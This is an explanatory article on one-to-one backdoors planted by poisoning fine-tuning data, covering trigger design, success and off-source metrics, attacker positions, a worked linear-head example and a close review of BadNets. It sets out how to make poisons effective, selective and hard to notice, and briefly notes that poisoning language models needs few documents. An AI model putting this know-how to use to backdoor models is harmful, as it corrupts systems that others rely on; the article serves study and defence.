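# One-to-one backdoors planted by fine-tuning a pre-trained model on poisoned data

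## What a one-to-one backdoor is, and who can plant one

A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model during training. The model works as its owner expects unless an input contains a pattern the attacker chose, called the trigger, in which case it gives the attacker's answer. The best-known example is in *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), where a road-sign detector read a stop sign with a small sticker on it as a speed-limit sign.

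A one-to-one backdoor is a selective version of this. The attacker picks a source class, which the model should misread, and a target class, which it should report instead. The model reads a stop sign with the sticker as a speed limit sign, but still reads a warning sign with the same sticker as a warning sign. Most published backdoors are many-to-one, meaning that the trigger sends inputs of any class to the target. Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020) noted in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* that most attacks and defences of the time dealt with this kind.

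Attackers usually plant a backdoor through data poisoning, which means slipping altered or mislabelled examples into data that somebody else will train on. The dataset need not be huge. Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020) point out in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* that people commonly download a model already trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, then adapt it to images they download of whatever interests them. An attacker who leaves a few poisoned images where such people will find them may never need access to the model.

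### Classifiers, features and heads

An image classifier is a function that takes the pixels of an image and returns one number per class. The class with the highest number is the model's answer. Between input and output sit layers of arithmetic, whose adjustable numbers are the weights. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Demon in the Variant*, write the whole thing in a form that is convenient here:

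F(x) = softmax(L(R(x)))

R, the feature extractor, is every layer except the last. It turns the image x into a list of numbers called the feature vector. L, the classification head, is the last layer. It computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of the features, and softmax rescales the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The head's only input is the feature vector, so if adding a sticker to the image doesn't change that vector, no choice of head weights can make the sticker change the prediction.

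Training adjusts a model's weights so that its outputs on a set of labelled examples move closer to the labels. The calculation is the same whether a label is right or wrong, so a mislabelled example changes the weights just as a correctly labelled one does.

There are three main ways to train a network. In training from scratch, the weights start as random numbers and the network learns everything from the user's dataset, which takes a lot of data and computing. In full fine-tuning, the user starts from a pre-trained model, usually replaces its head to suit the new classes, and continues to train all the weights. In frozen-feature fine-tuning, the user leaves the extractor unchanged and trains only the new head. Saha and colleagues mostly used frozen-feature fine-tuning. They took AlexNet, an image network from 2012, froze every layer but the last, and trained that layer from scratch. Gu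 and colleagues used an intermediate approach, retraining the last three layers of a network and keeping the earlier ones unchanged.

How the victim trains the model affects how much an attacker can work out beforehand. If the victim freezes a public extractor, the attacker can download the same extractor and compute the exact feature vector each poisoned image will have during training. If the victim fine-tunes the whole model, the attacker can compute the initial features, but they change during training. If the victim trains from scratch, the attacker has no features to look up until training begins.

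### The trigger and the mapping

The simplest trigger is a patch, and pasting one onto an image takes a single line:

x' = x(1 − m) + p·m

Here x is the original image, p is the patch, and m is a mask the same size as the image. The multiplication is pixel by pixel, so the patch replaces the original pixels where m is 1 and leaves them unchanged where m is 0. Shifting the ones in m moves the patch. In the main ImageNet experiments of Saha and colleagues, the patch measured 30 by 30 pixels on a 224 by 224 image, covering about 1.8% of it. If m takes values between 0 and 1, the same formula gives a faint overlay instead of an opaque patch.

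A trigger differs from an adversarial example, which is a small perturbation that an attacker computes against a trained model, usually for one particular input. The attacker can choose a trigger freely before training, because training gives it its effect. Backdoors also differ from targeted poisoning, which *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes as corrupting training data so that the model misclassifies a particular, unaltered test input. A backdoor attacker needs access both to training and to the test input, but the backdoor works on images the attacker had never seen when making the poison.

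What the trigger does to each class is a separate choice from what it looks like. Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues (2025), in *DeBackdoor*, describe it with a function φ that takes the true label y of an input and returns the label the attacker wants for the triggered version. Number the K classes from 0 to K − 1, and write s for the source class and t for the target class. The main mappings are then:

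- many-to-one: φ(y) = t for every y
- all-to-all: φ(y) = (y + 1) mod K, so each class becomes the next and the last becomes the first
- one-to-one: φ(s) = t, and φ(y) = y for every other y

The second half of the one-to-one definition is harder to meet, and definitions in the literature often leave it out. Popovic and colleagues' definition covers only what happens to the source class. *BadPatches* (2025), a paper on backdoors in vision models, defines a "source-specific" attack by where the attacker draws the poisoned samples from, while Gao and colleagues define a "class-specific" attack by whether the trigger's effect depends on the class of the input. An attack can meet the first of these two definitions without meeting the second, because drawing the poisoned samples from the source class doesn't guarantee that the trigger will work only on that class.

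A backdoor that depends on the true class may be harder to plant than a many-to-one backdoor, because the model has to recognize the trigger and the class together rather than the trigger alone. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of adding target classes in *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping*, using CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. When 0.2% of the data was poisoned, a single-target backdoor worked on 87.8% of triggered images, compared with 50.7% for five target classes and 43.8% for ten. At 5% poison, the rates were 97.4% for one target and 86.7% for ten. None of these was a one-to-one backdoor, which only has to distinguish the source class from everything else, so the numbers do not carry over directly. They do suggest that a rule that depends on the class needs more poisoned examples than one that ignores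 it.

Terminology varies between papers. "Single-source", "source-specific" and "class-specific" usually mean roughly what "one-to-one" means here. But *T-Backdoor* (Miah, Vu and Bi, 2026) uses "one-to-one" for one trigger that leads to one target, whatever the source, and "sample-specific" for the case where only certain victim classes should respond. The survey *Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) instead uses "sample-specific" for a trigger whose pattern changes from image to image.

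### Three measurements

Whether a backdoor is one-to-one is something to measure on the finished model, and it takes three numbers.

- Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary, untriggered test inputs that the model classifies correctly.
- Attack success rate is the share of triggered source-class inputs that the model assigns to the target class.
- Off-source rate is the share of triggered inputs from all the remaining classes, leaving out both source and target, that the model also assigns to the target class.

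A one-to-one backdoor has high clean accuracy, a high attack success rate and a low off-source rate. All three metrics are needed to identify one. A broken model that answers "speed limit" to every image has a perfect attack success rate but low clean accuracy. A model with no backdoor has high clean accuracy and a low off-source rate, but a low attack success rate. In practice, the many-to-one backdoor is the one mistaken for a one-to-one backdoor, because it has high clean accuracy and a high attack success rate, the two numbers that papers normally report.

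An experiment by Tang and colleagues shows how easily a backdoor intended to be one-to-one can spread to other classes. They pasted a small box onto 200 traffic-sign images from one source class, labeled them as the target class, and mixed them into a training set, where they made up 0.5% of the data. The resulting model had a clean accuracy of 96.5% and misread 99.6% of triggered source-class images as the target. But it also assigned the target label to 54.6% of triggered images taken across all classes. That figure includes the source class, so the rate for the other classes is somewhat lower, but one class among many cannot account for much of it. The two usual measures, clean accuracy and success rate on the source class, do not reveal this spread.

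Tang and colleagues tried to remedy this by adding cover images, which are training images from other classes that carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. In one test with cover images, the model misclassified only 12.1% of triggered images from other classes. Miah and colleagues use the same kind of image to train spiking networks, which process brief pulses instead of continuous values, when they want the trigger to work only on certain victim classes.

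Definitions of attack success rate differ in whether they count images that already belong to the target class. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) averages over the whole test set, and Popovic and colleagues deliberately keep target-class images in the count. This hardly matters for a strong many-to-one backdoor, as they say, but it does for a weak one. On a test set with ten equal classes, a clean model that classifies every image correctly scores 10%, because the target class's own images count as successes. If the trigger works on half of the other images, the score is 55% instead of 50%.

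The success rate of a one-to-one backdoor has to be measured on the source class alone, with a separate figure for the other classes. If the rate is instead the share of inputs from all classes for which the model's answer equals φ(y), a clean model can score up to 95% on twenty equally sized classes, because φ(y) = y for every class but one.

Some experiments cannot measure an off-source rate. Most tests by Saha and colleagues use a classifier with only two classes, the source and the target, so there is no third class whose triggered images could be misclassified as the target. Any triggered source image that the model misclassifies must also land in the target class. A strong result in these tests shows that the trigger works on the source class, but not whether it would work on other classes.

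The same figures for a clean model also help. Saha and colleagues observe that a bigger patch may hide the object at some positions, which would cause mistakes even in a model nobody has tampered with.

### Who is in a position to plant one

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attackers of machine learning systems by what they control: training data, labels, model weights, source code, test inputs, or only the ability to send queries. All backdoor attackers need some control over the test input, because someone has to present the trigger. They differ in how they influence the model beforehand, and most experiments in this field assume one of four positions.

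| The attacker controls | The attacker must know | The victim can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the fine-tuning data | The victim's classes; for some clean-label poisons, also the pre-trained model or a close stand-in | All the training data, the downloaded model, the training run and the finished model |
| Part of the data for training from scratch | The victim's classes; some attacks also assume the architecture and training settings | All the training data, the training run and the finished model |
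| The published weights | The victim's classes, if the trigger is to reach a chosen target after fine-tuning | The weights, or only the model's answers if the supplier keeps the weights back; usually not the original data |
| The whole training run | The data and architecture, which the user hands over | The finished model and its accuracy on data the user held back |

Of the four attackers, someone who contributes to a fine-tuning dataset has the least control over the victim's system, and knows a good deal that is useful. For the crude version of the attack, which uses patched and mislabelled images, the attacker only needs to know the class names. However, a person who looks through the images can see both the patch and the wrong label. Clean-label poisons have labels that look right, and the attacker instead alters the pixels to change the features a model extracts from the images. To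 do this, the attacker needs a feature extractor. Goldblum and colleagues consider this realistic, since most people fine-tune from a handful of standard public models, and an attacker can craft poisons on a similar model, expecting its features to resemble the victim's.

An attacker who poisons data for training from scratch has the same kind of access but lacks the shared starting point. Researchers disagree on what else to assume the attacker knows. Tang and colleagues assume the attacker knows the architecture, the optimisation algorithm and the training settings, but not the trained weights or anyone else's data. In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026), the attacker knows only the dataset. Wang and colleagues test their attack both with and without knowledge of the victim's training details, which is probably the fairest approach.

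The publisher of a poisoned checkpoint, a pre-trained model whose weights already contain a backdoor, has full control of the model, but only until the victim downloads it. That is enough if the victim uses the model unchanged. If the victim fine-tunes it for a new task, however, an attacker who does not know that task's labels cannot aim the trigger at one of them and may achieve only a general loss of accuracy, as Gao and colleagues describe. A one-to-one backdoor is especially vulnerable to this problem because it needs two particular classes to exist in the new task.

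An attacker who runs the whole training, typically because the user has outsourced it, can poison data, change settings or edit weights directly. Gao and colleagues report that such attackers usually achieve success rates close to 100%, and note that they can also include evasion of known defences in the training objective. The attacker doesn't have the user's held-out test data, but this is a small obstacle because that data contains no triggers, so a backdoored model still passes the test.

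Li and colleagues distinguish attacks through third-party datasets, training platforms and models, and observe that the attacker's powers grow along that list as the defender's shrink. An attack that needs only the dataset is also available to attackers who control more. Results about poisoned fine-tuning data are therefore some evidence about the stronger positions too, but a near-perfect result from an attacker who ran the training is little evidence of what a few bad images can do.

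A victim of poisoned data can in principle inspect everything, but that advantage depends on having something to compare against. Published work assumes defenders with different resources, and a defence built for one may be useless to another. The defender in *Decoy Shortcuts* controls training completely but has no extra clean examples and does not know whether the dataset is poisoned. Tang and colleagues give their defender a small clean set, between 1% and 10% of the size of the training set. Popovic and colleagues consider the hardest case, a developer who has bought a model as a sealed program and has a few clean samples but no access to the weights or training data.

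### How much poison is 10%?

Papers usually give the size of an attack as a percentage, but the same amount of work by the attacker can give different percentages depending on which images are counted in the total. Saha and colleagues added 100 poisoned images to a target class of 800 clean ones and described about 12.5% of the target data as poisoned, which is 100 divided by 800. The poisons are 11.1% of the 900 images then in the class, and 5.9% of the full 1,700 training images, which include 800 from the source class. In a dataset of twenty classes with 800 images each, the same 100 poisons would be 0.6%.

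The same paper later changes the denominator it uses for the share of poisoned images. It reports adding 400 poisons to the 800 target images as 33%, which is 400 divided by 1,200. The earlier 12.5% was calculated by dividing by the original target images alone, which would make this share 50%. In the twenty-class experiment, with around 1,100 training images per class, 400 poisons make up roughly 27% of the enlarged target class and 1.8% of the whole set. A reader who compares "33%" with "1.8%" would think the second attack needs far fewer poisoned images, though both use 400.

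Surveys such as those by Li and colleagues and Abbasi and colleagues define the poisoning rate as a share of the whole training set, which is a sensible convention for many-to-one attacks. Some ambiguity remains. Gu and colleagues choose a fraction of the training images and add triggered copies of them to the set, so a fraction of 10% yields a set that is 9.1% poisoned, and a fraction of 100% yields one that is half poisoned. Miah and colleagues pool the poisons for all targets into one ratio, so an attack with four targets at 4% has an average of 1% for each. Tang and colleagues include cover images in the contaminated share, although those images are correctly labeled and serve to restrain the backdoor.

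For a one-to-one attack on a fine-tuned model, the share of the whole dataset is probably the least informative of these figures. The poisons all carry the target label, whether the attacker mislabelled them or made them look like the target class, and their effect on the head depends particularly on the clean images of the source and target classes. Adding fifty unrelated classes would shrink the percentage without changing the number of poisons. Readers can work out any of the percentages from the number of poisons and the number of clean images in the source and target classes, but they can't recover those counts from any single percentage.

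## A worked example: how retraining the last layer turns one class into another

A toy model small enough to work by hand shows what a classification head must learn for a one-to-one backdoor to exist. Its numbers are made up to keep the arithmetic easy.

The victim has downloaded a feature extractor, frozen it, and trained a new head for three classes: the source, the target and a third class that the attacker wants to leave unaffected. The head gives a clean image a score of 4 for its own class and 0 for the other two. The extractor produces four features, one for each class and one for the trigger, which is 1 if the image carries the trigger and 0 otherwise. The head multiplies the trigger feature by a separate weight for each class and adds the result to that class's score. Suppose training on poisoned data has set these weights to −3 for the source, +3 for the target and 0 for the third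 class.

| Triggered image of | Source score | Target score | Third-class score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source class | 4 − 3 = 1 | 0 + 3 = 3 | 0 | Target |
| Target class | 0 − 3 = −3 | 4 + 3 = 7 | 0 | Target |
| Third class | 0 − 3 = −3 | 0 + 3 = 3 | 4 | Third class |

The source image flips and the third-class image does not, even though the trigger changes the scores of both by exactly the same amounts. The changes must be the same because a linear head only adds up contributions, so the trigger's contribution cannot depend on what else is in the picture. The trigger is selective because its −3 lowers the source score, and only source images had any points in that score to begin with.

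A single linear layer is a fairly realistic simplification. *TrojanZoo* (2020), a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, notes that most models people put on top of a downloaded extractor are fairly simple, for example one fully connected layer, and behave almost linearly.

### The condition for a one-to-one backdoor

Write m for the own-class margin, the amount by which a clean image's own class beats the others (4 above), and w_s, w_t and w_o for the trigger weights of the source, target and third class. A triggered source image scores m + w_s, w_t and w_o, so the target overtakes the source when w_t − w_s is greater than m. A triggered third-class image scores w_s, w_t and m + w_o, and stays ahead of the target as long as w_t − w_o is less than m. Both hold when

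w_t − w_o < m < w_t − w_s

When w_o is 0, as in the example, the target's trigger weight must be less than m, and the gap between the target and source weights must be greater than m. Here the target's trigger weight is 3, m is 4 and the gap is 6, so both conditions hold.

So w_s must be lower than w_o. The trigger has to count as evidence against the source class in particular, because evidence for the target is not enough. If w_s and w_o were both 0, raising w_t would change no predictions until it passed 4, and then both classes would flip together, which is a many-to-one backdoor.

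Real feature extractors seldom have a single trigger feature. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) writes the features of a triggered image as f(x) + δ, where δ is the shift caused by the trigger and may be spread over many features. The condition still holds if each w is taken to be the dot product of the class's weights and δ. The paper also examined seven backdoored models and found that the abnormal weight changes in the last layer differed between architectures, so real models are unlikely to show the exact −3, +3, 0 pattern.

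Margins also vary from image to image, so the condition can hold for some images in a class and not others. The attack success rate is roughly the share of source images whose margin over the target class is less than w_t − w_s. The off-source rate is the share of other images whose margin over the target is less than the target's weight minus that of their own class. A perfect one-to-one backdoor needs a trigger strong enough to flip even the source image with the largest margin, but too weak to flip any image from another class. Images from classes that already resemble the target should be the first of those to flip as the trigger gets stronger.

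### How training finds these weights

Nobody sets the trigger weights by hand. They come out of ordinary training, usually with the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the labelled class. For one training image, the gradient of this loss with respect to the weight from a feature z to class k is

(p_k − y_k) · z

where p_k is the model's probability for class k, and y_k is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the rest. Training moves each weight a small step against its gradient.

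A poisoned example of the crude kind is a triggered source image with the target label. With all trigger weights at 0, its scores are 4 for the source class and 0 for each of the other two, which softmax turns into probabilities of about 96.5%, 1.8% and 1.8%. The first training step on this image therefore raises w_t and lowers w_s by nearly the same amount, 0.982 and 0.965 times the learning rate, and barely changes w_o.

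If they keep moving symmetrically, to −w and +w, the gap between them is 2w. The source class flips once w passes m/2 (2 here), but the third class does not flip until w reaches m (4 here). The backdoor is one-to-one between those two values, and the attacker created this range simply by drawing all the poisoned examples from the source class. If half of them had come from the third class, the first step would have been about −0.49, +0.98 and −0.49, and the two classes would have flipped together.

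The symmetry is only approximate, because w_o also falls slightly. Following the gradient in small steps, with all other weights fixed, the source class flips at trigger weights of about −1.95 (source), +2.05 (target) and −0.10 (third class). The third class flips at about −3.25, +3.62 and −0.37, after roughly four and a half times as much training. By then the head gives the poisoned examples a 93% probability of being the target, but cross-entropy is still falling. Longer training can therefore make the backdoor leak, because no training image shows the trigger on a third-class object and so none penalises the leak. Cover images add that penalty, which is consistent with the drop in leakage that Tang and colleagues saw when they added them to traffic-sign data.

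Leakage isn't inevitable, though, because clean margins grow during training too. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves a result about linear models that can classify their whole training set correctly. Under gradient descent on this kind of loss, the weights keep growing in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, and their direction approaches the one that separates the classes by the widest margin. If the toy's whole head trains in this way, the widest-margin solution has trigger weights of −m, +m and 0. A triggered third-class image then scores −m, m and m, an exact tie between the target and its own class. Training therefore moves the toy towards the point where leakage begins, and whether a real model leaks would depend on details that the toy leaves out. The weights also approach this solution's direction very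 slowly, so a fine-tuning run of ordinary length may stop well short of it.

### Why few poisoned examples are enough

Before the attacker begins, pre-training has already produced an extractor that separates the classes. If the extractor responds to the trigger at all, triggered images are also separable from clean ones. Retraining the head then only has to set three trigger weights.

Clean images, including those from the source class, contribute nothing to the gradient for the trigger weights, because the feature z is 0 for every one of them. Adding more clean images dilutes the poison and slows the change in these weights, since each step averages over the dataset, but it doesn't change the direction in which they move.

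Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, proved a general version of this. Their clean data occupies only s of the d dimensions available to a linear classifier, and the trigger moves an input in a direction that clean data never uses. If the learner picks any classifier that fits the whole training set, enough mislabelled, triggered examples will plant a backdoor with high probability. The number needed depends on the complexity of the classifier and the success rate the attacker wants, but not on the size of the clean dataset, so the poisoned share can be arbitrarily small. When d is sufficiently larger than s, the attacker doesn't need to know which directions are free, because a random one will mostly avoid the clean data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports a similar pattern in language models, where the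 attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their percentage.

They attribute the undamaged clean accuracy to spare capacity. They define a model class's memorization capacity as the number of separate sets of irrelevant inputs that it can label in any way while still classifying real data correctly. For the linear classifier above, this capacity is at least d − s. A backdoor in their sense is possible exactly when the capacity to memorize triggered inputs is at least one. The capacity can be zero, for instance for a linear classifier whose clean data fills the whole input space. The attacker then has no unused direction, and any change that makes the trigger work must also make some clean predictions wrong.

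In *Understanding Backdoor Attacks through the Adaptability Hypothesis*, Xian, Wang and colleagues (2023) proposed that in an effective attack, adding the poisoned data should hardly change the model's predictions on the original data, provided that the poisoned data lie far from the original data. They derived this hypothesis from kernel methods, which predict by comparing an input with the training examples, and then checked it on deep networks. The toy model is an extreme case, since training its trigger weights changes no clean predictions.

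Wang, Xian and colleagues (2023) point out in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* that neither account lets an attacker or a defender predict how well a particular trigger will work. Their analysis relates success to the share of poisoned data and to the direction and size of the trigger. For normally distributed clean data, the best direction is the one in which that data varies least, because the data offers the least resistance to the backdoor there. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same conclusion for linear classifiers when the poisoned examples come only from the source class.

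Flynn and colleagues held the trigger at a fixed strength at test time and varied its strength in the poisoned training images. As the training trigger got stronger, attack success rose, peaked and then fell. They also saw this in ResNet-18, a standard image network, trained on two CIFAR-10 classes with 5% of the data poisoned. The toy example shows why success fell. If the trigger feature is 10 during training instead of 1, weights a tenth as large are enough to fit the poisoned examples, and the gradient fades once they fit. A test image whose trigger feature is only 1 then gets too small a push toward the target class.

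Hayase and Oh (2022), in *Few-shot Backdoor Attacks via Neural Tangent Kernels*, give a formula for this effect. A neural tangent kernel approximates a network's training by that of a linear model, whose features are the gradients of the network's output with respect to its weights. For such a model with labels of +1 and −1, adding one poisoned example x_p with label y_p changes the prediction on a triggered test image x_a by

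[φ(x_p) · (I − P)φ(x_a)] / [φ(x_p) · (I − P)φ(x_p)] × (y_p − f(x_p))

Here φ gives the features, f is the model before poisoning, and (I − P) removes every part of a feature vector that combinations of clean images could produce. Only the remainder matters, which in the toy example is the trigger feature. If that feature's value is r in training and 1 at test time, the fraction equals 1/r, so halving the trigger's training value doubles the effect.

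That relation must break down for extremely faint triggers, because training would take far too long to fit them. Still, when Hayase and Oh let an optimiser design the poisoned images, it did weaken the pattern, most of all when it had few images. They trained a network to tell trucks from deer, with faint stripes as the trigger. Ten optimised images gave an attack success rate of 72.1%, compared with 21.3% for ten ordinary ones, and it took about a hundred ordinary images to reach 79.1%. Claims that a handful of images is enough are therefore much truer of optimised poison than of pasted stickers.

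In *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) prove that a single poisoned example can be enough to plant a backdoor. They also prove that a linear model poisoned in a direction where clean data has zero mean and variance gives the same outputs on clean inputs as an unpoisoned one. The proof requires the poisoned example to be large enough to outweigh the clean data, and the attacker activates the backdoor by adding a multiple of that example to the input. On real benchmarks, much smaller examples achieved 100% success, but Peinemann and colleagues do not address whether anyone would notice them.

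An older explanation is overfitting. *Backdoor Smoothing* (Grosse, Lee and colleagues, 2020) records the hypothesis that backdoors arise in transfer learning because the fine-tuning set has fewer examples than the model has parameters. The toy example suggests that this is about half right. Spare parameters do leave the trigger weights free, but the head uses them to learn a rule that applies to every image rather than to memorize particular ones. Two published results point the same way. *Backdoor Smoothing* found that the model's decision function is smoother around triggered inputs, whereas overfitting would suggest a more jagged one. Hayase and Oh compared their kernel with the Laplace kernel, in which a training example mainly affects its close neighbours. With their kernel, one poisoned example controlled all the triggered images used to design it, while with the Laplace kernel, ten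 controlled only 11%.

### Where the toy breaks down

Real clean images vary at least slightly in almost every direction, including the trigger's, so training on them does limit the trigger weights, and the share of poisoned data matters again. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) analysed a two-class model with frozen features and mislabelled source-class poison. They found that the trigger strength needed for a given success rate scales as π^(−1/2), where π is the poisoned share of the source class. An attacker with a hundredth of the poison therefore needs a trigger ten times as strong.

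The example fails more seriously when the features themselves change, as they do in full fine-tuning. Seddik and Seddik represent this with one extra nonlinear feature that adapts to the poisoned data. The required trigger strength then grows only as π^(−1/4), where π is the poisoned share, so cutting the poison to a hundredth requires a trigger about 3.2 times as strong. With or without this feature, the loss of clean accuracy is negligible when π is small. In their experiments on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, neural networks that were free to learn features also needed a weaker trigger than those with fixed features at every poisoned share tested. Freezing the extractor makes an attack easy to calculate, but the attack probably needs a stronger trigger or more poison than it would if the features could change.

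It is harder to say how changes in the features affect the off-source rate, because nearly all of this theory has only two classes. A network that can alter its features might learn one that responds only when the trigger and the source class appear together. The target's weight on that feature could then grow arbitrarily large without affecting any other class, and the toy's upper limit would disappear. But the feature that adapts in Seddik and Seddik's model aligns with the trigger itself, and a feature that detects only the trigger makes a backdoor stronger without making it more selective. If the trigger never appears on other classes in the training data, such a feature fits the data just as well as one that detects the combination.

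The toy example also doesn't show that a pre-trained model is easier to poison than a new one. Hayase and Oh tested both with ConvNeXt, a modern image network, on two ImageNet classes that Saha and colleagues had used. Trained from scratch, the network reached an attack success rate of 50% with a single ordinary poisoned image. The pre-trained version was slightly more resistant. One possible reason is that good features increase the margin m, putting clean images further from the decision boundary, so the trigger has to move them further. The reported clean accuracies were at least 99% in every case for the pre-trained network and above 90% in every case for the one trained from scratch, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

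## BadNets: the stop sign read as a speed limit

In 2017 Gu and colleagues planted backdoors with patched and mislabelled training images, a method that much later work still uses. They first trained a classifier of handwritten digits from scratch on poisoned data, then fine-tuned a detector of American traffic signs on poisoned data. Finally, they tested what happens when someone reuses the poisoned sign network for Swedish signs.

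In all three cases, the attacker supplies the network, either by training it for a customer or by publishing it for download. But the digit and American sign attacks work mainly by changing the training data, so they are also relevant to an attacker who can only change that data.

### Ninety pairs of digits

The digits come from MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images. The network had two convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, followed by two fully connected layers. Trained on clean data, it classified 99.5% of test digits correctly. Gu and colleagues write that they "re-train" this network on poisoned data. They presumably started from random weights, because the customer in this scenario supplies only an architecture and a dataset.

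One trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, and another was a small pattern of bright pixels in the same place. That corner is always dark in clean images. For each attack, Gu and colleagues chose a source digit and a target digit, and labeled triggered copies of the source as the target. They tried all 90 possible pairs.

Gu and colleagues report that with the single-pixel trigger, the error on clean digits was between 0.45% and 0.67%, compared with 0.5% for the unpoisoned network. The least successful of the 90 attacks, which turned 1s into 5s, failed on 0.09% of the 1s with the trigger. The standard test set has 1,135 images of a 1, so it failed on a single image.

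We can't tell from these figures whether any of the 90 backdoors was one-to-one, because they include no off-source rate. The description of the poisoning leaves this unclear too. Gu and colleagues picked random training images, added copies with the trigger, and labelled the copies according to the goal of the attack. If they picked only source digits, no training image showed the trigger on any other digit. If they picked from all ten digits and labelled the other nine correctly, those copies acted as cover images, and the backdoor probably fired only on its source digit.

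The all-to-all version of the attack, in which every digit becomes the next, is more informative about selectivity. The network gave the intended wrong answer on all but 0.56% of triggered images. A linear head with one trigger feature cannot do this, because each digit's trigger weight would have to be higher than the previous digit's, and 0's would have to be higher than 9's. The network must therefore have combined the trigger with the digit's identity somewhere in its earlier layers. It could learn to do so from triggered training examples of all ten digits, which a one-to-one attack without cover images does not provide.

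The digit experiment gives little indication of how few poisoned images are enough. Gu and colleagues report results for poisoned shares of 10%, 33% and 50%, and even 10% is at least 6,000 images. In some runs they also had to change the step size or batch size to get training to converge, which an attacker who only contributes data can't do.

A high success rate on digits is also weak evidence about deep networks in particular, because a linear model can reach one too. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, stamped a white 3-by-3-pixel square on 5% of 8,000 MNIST images and trained logistic regression, a single linear layer applied directly to the pixels. The many-to-one attack worked on 98.6% of triggered images and left clean accuracy at 90%. The square was in an unused corner of the image, which is about the easiest place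 for a trigger.

### The American sign detector

Gu and colleagues used Faster R-CNN, a detector that both finds and names the objects in a photograph. One network extracts features from the whole image, a second proposes regions that may contain an object, and a third classifies each region. Their dataset had 8,612 images of American roads, with signs grouped into stop, speed-limit and warning signs.

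The paper does not state which weights the detector started from. With their code, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg published instructions for downloading models pre-trained on ImageNet and training the detector from one called ZF, a 2013 network whose convolutional layers match those in the paper. The released code differs slightly from the original, but the detector in the paper was very probably a fine-tuned ImageNet network too.

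The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note and placed near the bottom of the sign. In the short workshop version of the paper, Gu and colleagues describe pasting the yellow square onto every stop sign in the training images and relabelling those signs as speed-limit signs, so all the poisoned examples came from the source class. They scaled the square in proportion to the sign but did not adjust it for the viewing angle.

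| Detector | Clean stop signs correct | Clean speed-limit signs correct | Clean warning signs correct | Triggered stop signs read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpoisoned | 89.7% | 88.3% | 91.0% | not reported |
| Yellow square | 87.8% | 82.9% | 93.3% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 88.4% | 76.3% | 91.4% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 89.9% | 84.7% | 93.1% | 93.7% |

Gu and colleagues report that the backdoors lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point. On average that holds for the yellow square and the flower, but the bomb lowered it by 2.9 points. Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs, the target class, fell further, by between 3.6 and 12 points. A careful customer could notice such a drop, but it was probably an accident of the particular runs, because it almost vanished when Gu and colleagues repeated the experiment with their released code. In the repeat, accuracy on speed-limit signs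 was 83.3% without poison and between 82.1% and 84.1% with it.

The repeat also included the missing control, an unpoisoned detector. It classified fewer than 1.5% of stop signs with stickers as speed limits, compared with 90.9% to 92.1% for the poisoned detectors, so the stickers alone do not explain the result.

For a physical test, Gu and colleagues stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. The test used only one photograph of one sign, but it shows that a backdoor trained with digitally pasted triggers can also respond to a physical one.

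BadNets doesn't report how the detector classified warning signs with the sticker on them, and warning signs were the only class besides stop signs and speed-limit signs. The best-known example of a one-to-one backdoor was therefore intended to be one-to-one but not shown to be. When Tang and colleagues later poisoned traffic signs from a single source class without cover images, their trigger worked well beyond that class, so there is no good reason to assume that the BadNets trigger worked only on stop signs.

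Gu and colleagues also trained a detector on triggered signs with random wrong labels, aiming to cause any kind of failure. Its accuracy on signs with the yellow square sticker was 1.3%, while an unpoisoned detector's was 82.0% on the same signs and 90.0% on clean ones. They found three groups of neurons in the poisoned network's last convolutional layer that were active only when the sticker was present.

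### Reusing the network for Swedish signs

In the third experiment, a different victim downloads the poisoned American network and adapts it to Swedish signs using only clean data. Gu and colleagues retrained only the three fully connected layers, from scratch and for five classes. They probably reused the network with random wrong labels, since they compare that network's neurons before and after the retraining.

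| Swedish network built on | Accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy on triggered signs |
|---|---|---|
| Unpoisoned American network | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Poisoned network | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| Poisoned network, trigger neurons strengthened 20 times | 68.3% | 45.1% |
| Poisoned network, trigger neurons strengthened 100 times | 59.4% | 30.8% |

The backdoor survived but became weaker and less specific. Adding the trigger lowered the poisoned network's accuracy by 13.3 points, compared with 2.5 for the unpoisoned network. The effect varied by type of sign. On mandatory signs, the poisoned network lost 22.3 points and the unpoisoned one lost 4.8. On warning signs, the poisoned network lost 22.6 points, but most of that loss may have had nothing to do with the backdoor, since the unpoisoned network lost 17.3.

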